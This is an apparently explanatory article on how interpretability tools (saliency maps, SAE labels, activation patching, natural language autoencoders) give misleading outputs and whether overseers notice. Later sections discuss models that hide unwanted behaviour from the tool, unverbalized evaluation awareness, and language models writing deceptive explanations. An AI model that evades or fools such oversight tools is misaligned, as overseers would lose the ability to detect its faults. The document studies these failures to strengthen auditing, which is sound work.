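# Misleading interpretability outputs as a test of whether overseers check their tools or defer to them

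## What is tested when the interpretability tool is made to be wrong?

Interpretability tools are methods for identifying what in an AI model or its input led to its behaviour. Developers, outside auditors, doctors and data scientists use them to judge whether a model is safe to rely on, and AI systems now do some of this auditing too. Here, "overseer" means any person or AI system doing this work. Because the tools are imperfect, researchers also test overseers by giving them a wrong tool output and recording whether they notice the error or accept the output unchecked.

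These experiments imitate situations like one from early 2026, when Anthropic's auditors were examining its language model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early training versions sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or Spanish when the prompt was entirely in English. One of the auditors' tools turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that in one such case the descriptions suggested the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. The researchers investigated further by changing "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They also followed the lead into the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with untranslated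 answers.

Suppose the description had been wrong, perhaps because two transcripts were mixed up or because the tool invented it. An auditor who checked the training data would find no support for the description and start to doubt the tool, while one who accepted it without checking would put it in the release report. When the tool works, both auditors reach the same conclusions, so experimenters deliberately make it produce wrong outputs to find out whether an auditor checks the tool or defers to it.

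### What the tools put in front of an overseer

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a prediction. For a model that rates loan applicants, the parts are features such as income and age. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction among these features. For an image, the parts are pixels or patches, and a saliency map shows their scores as a heat map over the image. A radiologist who sees a bright area over the left lung takes it to mean that the model relied on that area.

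An additive model needs no separate explainer because its prediction is a constant plus f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, with one curve per input variable (sometimes with a fixed function applied to the total). An overseer can plot the curve for age and read off how much being 60 adds to a predicted risk. The plot shows exactly what the model computes, though a reader can still mistake it for a fact about the world.

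Language models need other tools because their intermediate state is a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. The logit lens applies the matrix that normally turns the final state into scores for the next token to activations from a middle layer instead. The overseer gets a ranked list of the tokens that the model seems to predict at that layer.

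A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called SAE features, from a large dictionary. A dictionary can hold millions of features, far too many for people to interpret by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper from the research group EleutherAI, describes a pipeline in which language models write the labels. The overseer therefore reads a short phrase guessed by another model, with a number beside it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that SAE features can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. If a concept has no feature, the readout shows nothing for it, and an overseer could easily take that as a sign that nothing is wrong.

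Steering intervenes on the model, whereas the other tools describe it. The researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and watches how the output changes. In one test, the same team took a couplet that Opus 4.6 would have ended with "rabbit" and pushed the activations towards "mouse" at the line break, which succeeded roughly half the time.

An activation explainer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The Opus 4.6 audit used a type called a natural language autoencoder, which starts as two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation vector h into a text z. The other, cut off at the layer h came from, turns z back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared distance between that vector and h small. The researchers measure the fit as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better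 than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy; their autoencoder reached 0.6 to 0.8. The training objective does not require z to be true, or even legible. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that the method relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the description can't be checked against it directly.

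### Four possible outcomes

A tool output is right or wrong, and the overseer follows it or overrides it.

| | Overseer follows the tool | Overseer overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool output is right** | Correct verdict, with or without a check | Needless distrust |
| **Tool output is wrong** | Wrong verdict, and deference if the overseer did not check | Noticing |

Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A study that uses only correct outputs cannot test whether overseers override the tool when they should. Suppose a tool is right 94 times in 100. On those 94 cases, an overseer who copies every output gets the same score as one who checks every output competently. Only the other six cases separate them, since the copier gets none right and the checker gets all six. A total over all 100 would hide most of this difference,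 because the copier's 94% looks like excellent judgement. Any score for reliance also needs cases where the tool is right, because someone who rejects every output would get all six of the other cases right too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditing agents a hidden-behaviour model, which is trained to have a known unwanted behaviour so that an audit of it can be marked right or wrong. Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause more effectively than agents without it. This is good evidence that the tool helps, but it doesn't show what the same agents would do with a false description.

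A wrong output can also either miss a real problem or report one that does not exist. An overseer who defers to the tool may approve an unsafe model in the first case. In the second, deferring leads to a delayed release or a search for a nonexistent fault. An overseer might notice one kind of error but not the other, so an experiment should plant both.

### The cockpit experiments

In aviation research for NASA in the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied what they called automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, distinguishes two errors. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or against what the other instruments show. An overseer who defers to an interpretability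 tool would make an omission error if its output were wrongly clean and a commission error if it were wrongly incriminating.

In Skitka's first study, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention, and press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map or a gauge ran into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that displayed the action to take at each event. Across 100 events, the aid displayed no message for six and a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map, which showed the correct answer on the same screen, were always accurate.

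Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events. Students with it missed 2.44, even though the scoring generously counted any button press as noticing the event. (The report's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. About 23% of them followed all six, and one person followed none. There is no comparison group for this measure because the other students received no instructions from the aid.

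The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they followed it even when it was wrong. This is evidence against excessive trust as the explanation, and a reason to be wary of any study that measures trust by questionnaire alone. A better predictor was how strongly students agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Those who agreed more strongly followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

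Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. An evaluator who looked only at that total would have recommended the aid, perhaps rightly, but would not have learned that it made people far worse at catching the events it missed.

The counts don't show why a student followed a wrong instruction. According to Skitka, the student may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and given it less weight than the aid. These two causes would need different remedies, and her second study tried several. It put 144 students through the simulator, alone or in pairs, with different training and with or without the word "Verify" beside each instruction. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither a second crew member nor the prompt made a difference. Students who had been told that they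 must verify every instruction did not do significantly better than students with the ordinary training. Only explaining the two errors to students lowered the count, to 2.59 from 3.84 with ordinary training, but it did not reduce omissions.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots of glass cockpits, which have computer displays, in flight scenarios. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err, but this came from an analysis after the fact and may only show that careful people are more likely to say they feel accountable. When pilots described their decisions, they also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An experimenter who asks overseers afterwards whether they checked the interpretability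 tool should expect some similar false memories.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the concept to current AI systems. The error rates probably do not carry over to a model audit. An auditor usually has hours to work and no joystick to operate at the same time, but also has no gauge that is accurate by construction, so checking takes far more than a glance.

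### Where a wrong output comes from

The wrong instructions in Skitka's study were planted failures. The experimenter wrote them, knew they were wrong and decided how many there would be, which makes scoring easy. But planted failures can be unrealistic. A label swapped at random may be so absurd that noticing it takes no skill, or it may be a kind of mistake that the real tool never makes.

Real tools produce wrong outputs on their own, through faults in the method. Natural language autoencoders, for example, confabulate. When a passage is about a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the theme is usually right even where the detail is false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens, so they read for repetition. Reading for repetition would not help against the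 fault described in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Training of these explainers begins with examples in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking. An explainer that began with implausible statements instead reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An overseer who relied on the accuracy figure would have been wrongly reassured. Such faults are a kind of interpretability illusion, in which an output looks like an explanation but is not one. They make realistic test material, but the experimenter needs some independent way to know which outputs are false.

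The model under study can also cause a wrong output, if training has shaped its activations so that the tool shows no problem, or if the model can affect the tool's input. The concern is that these errors would not be random, and that the tool would report no problem where the model is hiding one. An overseer who catches planted mistakes scattered through the outputs has given little evidence that they would catch these errors too.

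The checks that can work depend on the source of the error. Rerunning the tool exposes a one-off mix-up between transcripts, but it won't reveal an error that the method makes every time. A second, unrelated method might catch a repeated error, unless the model influences both methods.

### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers already use these tools before they release models. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the natural language autoencoder detected what its makers call unverbalized evaluation awareness, cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not write so. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in use. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests) on a steering experiment that addressed the same worry. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations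 of being evaluated, some kinds of misaligned behaviour rose modestly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for such readings. Their indirect evidence is that the tool registers evaluation awareness more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often once a test has been rewritten to be more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the measure works on average, but weaker evidence that any single reading is correct.

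The public case for the alignment of Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, relies heavily on behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. The outside evaluation by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026). That report uses the alignment assessment of the models it covers to argue that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, but it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Interpretability tools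 are one of the few ways to check for evaluation awareness, and if they wrongly showed none, every behavioural test the model passed would seem to be stronger evidence than it is.

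## How can an interpretability output look right and be wrong?

An overseer who treats a tool's output as evidence about a model assumes that a different model would have produced a different output. In 2018, researchers at Google found that this assumption failed for some widely used tools, which produced almost the same picture for a trained image classifier and for one with random weights.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

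These tools draw saliency maps, the simplest of which is a gradient. If S(x) is the classifier's score for "bird" on image x, the map shows ∂S/∂x for every pixel, which is how fast the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. For a linear model with two inputs, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the map. Gradient maps of real networks tend to be noisy, and researchers have proposed many variants. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of images running from a blank baseline to the real image, then multiplies by the difference between the real image and the baseline.

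Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the saliency map after each step. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same throughout can't reflect anything the original network learned. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it can only do by memorising. If this network's maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't explain how images relate to labels, such as how CT scans relate to diagnoses in the paper's example.

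Plain gradients and GradCAM, which computes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same on every architecture and dataset tested, no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

When integrated gradients and gradient × input were applied to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, its outline remained visible in the maps even after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The signs in these maps show whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the maps still matched fairly well. An overseer who judged by eye would have accepted a map that had lost the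 information in the signs.

The image itself supplies the structure that the weights no longer provide. Multiplying random gradients by the pixel values of a white digit on a black background produces a visible digit. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work that found Guided Backpropagation partly recovers its input. They also compare the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a model, and the two look strikingly similar. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted will naturally think the classifier relied on the bird, even though an edge detector would highlight the same outline.

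*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the images used. When each image held several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. Their maps picked out the right object and looked different for a random network. In a photograph with one bird in the middle, a correct map looks nearly the same as a tracing of the contents, so the check has trouble telling them apart. An overseer would do better to run the check on the kind of image under review than to rely on a published result.

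Researchers still use the test, but sometimes read too much into a pass, which shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a newer type of image classifier, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. A map can change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

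### A neuron with a different meaning in each corpus

A common way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, using questions from the website Quora. The sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron appeared to respond to song titles.

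On sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron in the same unmodified model responded most to statements that open with a date, such as one about an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. On a collection of novels, it responded most to descriptions of people taking things from pockets, coats and briefcases.

To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. Each set was either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of all 768 neurons in the layer), or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which text collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were a top ten or a random draw. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 neuron sets (80%), 27 of 33 random-direction sets (82%) and 4 of 29 random sentence sets (14%). Across four text collections, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct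 patterns on average.

The figure for random directions is the strongest evidence that a clear pattern can mislead. We have no reason to think BERT uses an arbitrary mix of neurons as a concept, yet such mixes looked meaningful just as often as real neurons did. The samples are small, but the gap between 82% and 14% is large. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the model uses a neuron for that concept.

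Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's sentence vectors. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the group farthest along a given direction differs between collections. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns of Italy are in the Alps, while those of Norway are near the Arctic coast, and someone who saw only the Italian list might wrongly conclude that "north" means mountains.

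Some of BERT's directions carried meaning in more than one collection of text. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction. Between 23% and 30% of neuron and word pairs showed such a trend within a single collection, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

An overseer can check the output by repeating the search on text from another source, which only requires running the model again. Including a few random directions as a control shows how often the procedure finds meaning where there is none.

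### A patch that works through an unused route

Heat maps and lists of top sentences come from observing a model. An obvious remedy is to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

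One component usually carries many kinds of information, so researchers often patch a single direction within it. Take a direction v of length one, and let p_A and p_B be how far the activations for inputs A and B extend along v. Patching from A into B gives

patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

which overwrites B's position along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

Suppose an activation has two components. Component one is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but no later part of the model uses it. Component two affects the output, but it is 0 on every input. In normal operation, then, the rest of the model gets no information from this activation about whether the input was A or B. Patching from A = (1, 0) into B = (−1, 0) along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 moves B's position along v from −1/√2 to 1/√2. This adds √2·v = (1, 1) to B, giving (0, 1). Component two is now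 1, so the patch changes the output through a component that is normally 0 for both inputs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In their toy network, the patch looks even more convincing. An input x produces three hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the middle value plus the last, so the network copies its input through the last value. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the diagonal of the first two hidden values gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher would hope to see this output after overwriting the input, but the last value is still 1.

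Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was to finish sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to copy the other name. That work found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons on the path between the two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless ran distributed alignment search on this MLP. This method optimises for a direction that changes the output as intended when it is patched.

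The researchers measured the model's preference for "Mary" as the gap between the scores (log-odds) for the two names. Patching the direction they found in the MLP's activations reduced this gap by 46.7% on average. To check the result, they split the direction into two parts, one of which cannot affect anything downstream because the MLP's output matrix multiplies it to zero. Patching only the other part reduced the gap by just 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, reduced the gap by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference. After a comparable split, the reduction was still 127.5%.

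Many such directions can exist, because the output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, a result similar to the one for the randomised image classifiers. They also found misleading directions for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, and they use this to explain why editing a fact can succeed in a layer where the fact apparently isn't stored. The edit can create a new pathway through the model.

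Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed the search method, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real representations are spread over many neurons and normally lie partly in directions that the next step ignores. A check that removes this part can therefore reject a good explanation.

Their demonstration uses the toy network. The last hidden value carries the signal, and everyone agrees that its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the right one. But part of that direction lies in the space that has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from input 5 into input 1 along it gives 1.8 instead of 5. The right direction therefore fails the test, because only 20% of the effect survives.

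However, the 20% depends on a choice of scale. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than that. Rescaled to length one, it gives an output of 5, the full effect. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but working through the patch shows otherwise.) Wu and colleagues are still right that the check can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy network, because the illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled. The network has a single output number, so only one direction affects it, and both candidates reduce to that direction. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so candidates need not reduce to the same direction, and the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% remains informative.

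They also doubt that the search found anything in GPT-2's MLP, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas their own studies have reached around 85%. They add that the percentage drop in the gap can mislead, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a drop of about 50%. That warning is fair in general but doesn't apply here, because GPT-2 started out favouring the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the gap takes the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one component's contribution can matter without flipping the answer.

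Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. The experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found that way may only return the other fact's answer, and it would probably fail on any new fact. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness, because it tested on new names, places and sentence templates.

The two groups agree more about what GPT-2 does than their argument suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got the intended answer in 4% of cases for the MLP and about 70% for the residual stream. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. An overseer who concluded from the successful patch that the model stores name position in the MLP would be wrong by either group's account. The simplest safeguard is to patch the whole component as well and, if a direction inside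 it has an effect that the component lacks, ask why. Even this can mislead, since other parts of a model sometimes compensate when a component changes.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

The pipelines that label SAE features typically start from texts on which the feature is active, so their labels have the same weakness as interpretations of BERT's neuron 221. They also produce so many labels that nobody reads most of them. Researchers therefore rely on automatic scores, which roughly measure how well a label predicts where the feature will be active.

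Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation test to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They found that the scores did not distinguish a language model trained on text from one with random weights.

A random network still turns each word into its own characteristic vector, and an autoencoder can find the direction that corresponds to "whale". The label "the word *whale*" then correctly predicts when the feature is active, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network has learned something about whales or uses the information. An auditor could make the same mistake with a feature labelled "deception" that tracks words such as "lie" and "trick" in the prompt. The feature could have an excellent score without indicating whether the model is deceiving anyone.

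The labels on a trained model may still be meaningful, since the model may well have features that a random one lacks and that the usual scores would not reveal. An overseer who wants to rely on a particular feature can train an autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model and check whether it finds an equally good match. The overseer can also steer with the feature, which should change the model's behaviour in the expected direction if the model uses it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since examined how the autoencoders themselves compare with chance.

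### Invented detail in activation explanations

An activation explainer produces whole sentences instead of a short label, which leaves more room for error. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. The researchers add activations from the model under study at the positions of placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, then ask a question in ordinary English, such as "What is this person's favorite food?" The roughly one million training examples included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks and tasks that required guessing the neighbouring text.

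An oracle can seem to read a model's thoughts when it has only recovered the prompt from the activations. To rule this out, researchers trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave each model only "My name is" and a name, so that the answers to questions about food or sport were in the model's weights but not in the prompt. Oracles for the open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for an untrained baseline, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The scores may be low partly because the activations encoded the facts poorly, since the models themselves dropped to near chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

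Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle is not trained to express uncertainty and often answers even when its confidence is low. On another task, it named a model's secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, but it was still wrong in about four cases out of five.

Later work has only partly improved on this. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still lists hallucination and vagueness among the main problems, and describes the capability gains from its better training as marginal. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of attaching a confidence estimate to an answer. The best was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. This suits a search for a secret word, but not for an unwanted behaviour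 that nobody has thought of, because an auditor can't include it in the list.

Natural language autoencoders, the explainers in the Opus 4.6 audit, write longer descriptions and invent more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each description into claims and compare these with the text the open model had read. For each of the four, over 75% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell.

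The same descriptions were useful. From the description alone, another language model could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can be useful and still be wrong because training rewards only reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the reconstruction score compares vectors, not claims. Even if the name is wrong, "his real name is Kristopher Ellis" can help with reconstruction by conveying that the passage is about a stage name and a real one.

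The judge checked claims against the text, though, so the 75% figure is not an error rate for claims about the model's internal state. A claim can be absent from the text and still be true of the model. The description of a user whose first language was "really" Russian had no support in the English prompt, yet it led Anthropic's researchers to a real fault in the training data. Overseers want these tools to reveal what the transcript doesn't show, and checking claims against the transcript cannot distinguish such discoveries from inventions.

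More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, reconstruction improved, but unsupported claims and badly written passages increased. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.96, but any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and the researchers leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more of these flaws. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from the earlier study on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. It also notes that the study did not address whether its language-model judge was a valid measure of plausibility.

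Changes to the method look more promising. Lek and colleagues altered the reward so that a description must help predict the range of activations compatible with it, rather than a single activation. This slowed the growth in unsupported claims while keeping substantial gains in usefulness. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports fewer false claims after extending the method, including by using activations from several layers and positions. It also reports that scores on every auditing test improved early in training, but some fell as training continued. A developer who stops training at the best reconstruction score may therefore choose a worse tool for audits.

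### Which errors show without a second test

Anyone who reads the description can see that it gives one man three real names. An overseer who also has the transcript can catch a name that contradicts it. Careful reading can be expected to find only these errors here, and it will miss an invented claim about the model's state that is consistent and plausible.

The remaining errors are not visible in the output. A Guided Backpropagation map outlines the bird whether or not the network has learned anything, and the label "song titles" fits the Quora questions it was based on. The patch changes GPT-2's scores in the intended direction, and the label on a random network's feature predicts when the feature is active. Reading such an output more closely could make an overseer more confident in it. In a study of 200 people, Xuan, Small and colleagues (*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, 2024)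 found that participants most often over-interpreted the explanations they understood best, though those explanations were sound.

Finding these errors takes a second test, and the access required depends on the test. Testing a neuron on new text requires only running the model and recording its activations. Randomising a classifier or patching a whole component requires control of the model's internals, and the comparison for SAE features requires training another autoencoder. An outside auditor who receives only a developer's charts and labels can't run any of these tests, even if they suspect an error. All of these errors also occur in models that do nothing to influence the tool.

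Planting a self-contradictory description tests whether an overseer reads attentively, while planting a well-formed label on the wrong feature tests whether they look for evidence beyond the output. For the second test, the experiment has to give overseers a way to get that evidence.

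## What changes if the model under study can influence the tool?

Interpretability methods produce errors whether or not a model has anything to hide. If the model can influence what the tool reports, the errors are concentrated among models with a hidden unwanted behaviour and make that behaviour appear absent, because a well-behaved model has no problem for the tool to miss.

A model can come to influence the tool's output without scheming. A developer might retrain a model each time the tool flags it and stop when the flag disappears. The training may have removed the behaviour, or only the trace that the tool detects. If only the trace is gone, the model behaves as badly as before, but the tool no longer flags it.

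### What a clean reading is worth

In a hypothetical example, an auditor runs a tool on 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are bad. The tool flags 45 of the bad models (90%) and 95 of the good ones (10%). Of the 860 models with clean readings, five are bad, so a clean reading lowers the chance that a model is bad from 5% to 0.6%.

If the bad models influence the tool so that they escape 80% of the flags they would otherwise have drawn, the tool flags nine of them and misses 41. The results for the good models don't change, so the tool gives 896 clean readings in total. A model with a clean reading then has a 41/896, or 4.6%, chance of being bad, compared with the auditor's estimate of 5% before running the tool.

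For other numbers, let p be the share of bad models, s and f the shares of bad and good models that the tool normally flags, and e the share of flags that bad models escape. Then

P(bad | clean) = p(1 − s(1 − e)) / [p(1 − s(1 − e)) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In the example, when e is about 89%, a clean reading carries no information about whether a model is bad, because the tool flags bad models as rarely as good ones. Above 89%, a clean reading makes it slightly more likely that the model is bad.

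The influence produced 36 wrongly clean readings, which lowered the tool's overall accuracy only from 90% to 86.4%. A random fault that reversed 36 of the 1,000 outputs would have done far less damage, because on average fewer than two of the reversed outputs would have been flags on bad models. A model with a clean reading would still have had about a 0.8% chance of being bad. Where the errors fall therefore matters much more than how many there are, and a tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to where they fall.

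An overseer who defers to the tool treats the 0.6% and 4.6% readings alike, because the tool labels both "clean". Checking every flag wouldn't help either, because the tool never flags the 41 bad models.

### A biased model with a clean explanation

Researchers have shown that explanations can be designed to mislead, and *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) found that language models asked to write the explanations can mislead too. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) measured how misleading explanations affect the people who read them.

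The participants were 47 law students. Sixteen reported in-depth knowledge of how US courts decide on bail, and the other 31 reported at least some familiarity. The data came from state courts and covered about 32,000 defendants released on bail, with 37 features for each. Defendants counted as risky if they had fled or committed a new crime after release.

The students first marked which features a model should use and which it should leave out. They were clearest about excluding race and gender, and their top two choices for inclusion were earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the students' top two choices. It was a set of if-then rules, one of which classed an African American man who did not pay rent as risky. The model was right on 83% of new cases.

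They also wrote three explanations of this model, each a set of rules fitted to copy its predictions. An explanation's fidelity is the share of defendants for whom it makes the same prediction as the model.

| What the participant saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
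| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and still match the answers of a model that uses it, because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a small example. Two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the model outputs yes when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation predicts yes when x₁ ≥ 0. The two agree on every case, so fidelity is perfect, yet the explanation names a feature that the model never uses. The reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder has the same weakness.

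Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw one of the four sets of rules, chosen at random, and its fidelity. The instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Students had no time limit. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it, and why.

Each of the four conditions had only about ten of the 41 participants, and 9.1% is one person in eleven. The jump from about 10% to 70% or 88% is still too large to attribute to chance. The difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people, so it is weak evidence that mentioning the wanted features raised trust further. Participants' written reasons fit the main result, since their trust depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared. The warning about correlation didn't stop most of them from trusting a model they would have rejected had they seen its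 rules.

The study has two gaps as a test of whether people notice misleading outputs. Participants had no data, no access to the model and no other explanation to compare, so the 88% figure measures how convincing an output is when it wrongly makes a model look clean, but not whether people would have checked the output if they could. Participants also never judged a sound model, so we can't distinguish noticing a problem from needless distrust.

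A small follow-up partly fills the first gap. The six remaining students could explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that overseers who can ask a tool their own questions are harder to mislead with a single selective answer. But asking questions only helps if the answers aren't misleading, and a model that could influence the tool might influence those answers too.

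### Nanda's argument for one layer among several

Much of the hope for interpretability rests on the idea that a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its activations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, instead of finding them one by one. Some researchers go further and think only interpretability can make safeguards highly reliable. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe this but argued against it in 2025.

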